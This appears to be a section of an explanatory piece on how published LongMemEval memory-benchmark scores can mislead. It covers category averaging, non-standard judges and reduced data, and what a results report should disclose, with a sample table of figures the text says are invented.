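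### What a report should disclose

Published LongMemEval scores can mislead when papers leave out details. Chanhnourack traced several of them. The memory product Mastra reports 94.87%, but this is an average of category scores. It answered 468 of the 500 questions correctly, or 93.6%. OMEGA's 95.4% is also an average of category scores. It answered 466 questions correctly, as graded by a judge other than the standard one. The system agentmemory V4 answered more questions correctly, 481, but it was tested on a version of the data that contains only the evidence sessions, about two per question.

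penfieldlabs asks testers to publish at least the method for loading conversations into memory, the embedding model (which the search uses to compare texts), the prompt for answers, the judge and its prompt, the number of runs and the variation between them. Chanhnourack adds the mark for every question, which lets other people run paired comparisons. Edogun and colleagues released both systems' answers to every question, so anyone can recalculate their results without paying for model calls.

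With invented figures, a results entry for LongMemEval might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | LongMemEval-S, cleaned version of September 2025, all 500 questions |
| Memory | Loading prompt, embedding model and number of passages retrieved |
| Reader | Model and dated version, full prompt, no tools |
| Judge | Model and dated version, full prompt; agrees with people on 95% of 200 random answers and accepts 8% of 200 vague wrong ones |
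| Correct answers in three runs | 451, 448 and 455 |
| Answerable questions and questions to decline, first run | 425 of 470 and 26 of 30 |
| Second marking of the first run | 4 marks changed, total 449 |
| Same reader with no history | 31 |
| Same reader with the full history | 402 |
| Same reader with plain search | 446 |
| First run against plain search | 31 questions won, 26 lost |
| Interests | The testers developed the memory system but not the benchmark |

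The first run answered five more questions correctly than plain search. If two equally good systems disagreed on 57 questions, their scores would differ by at least that much about 60% of the time.
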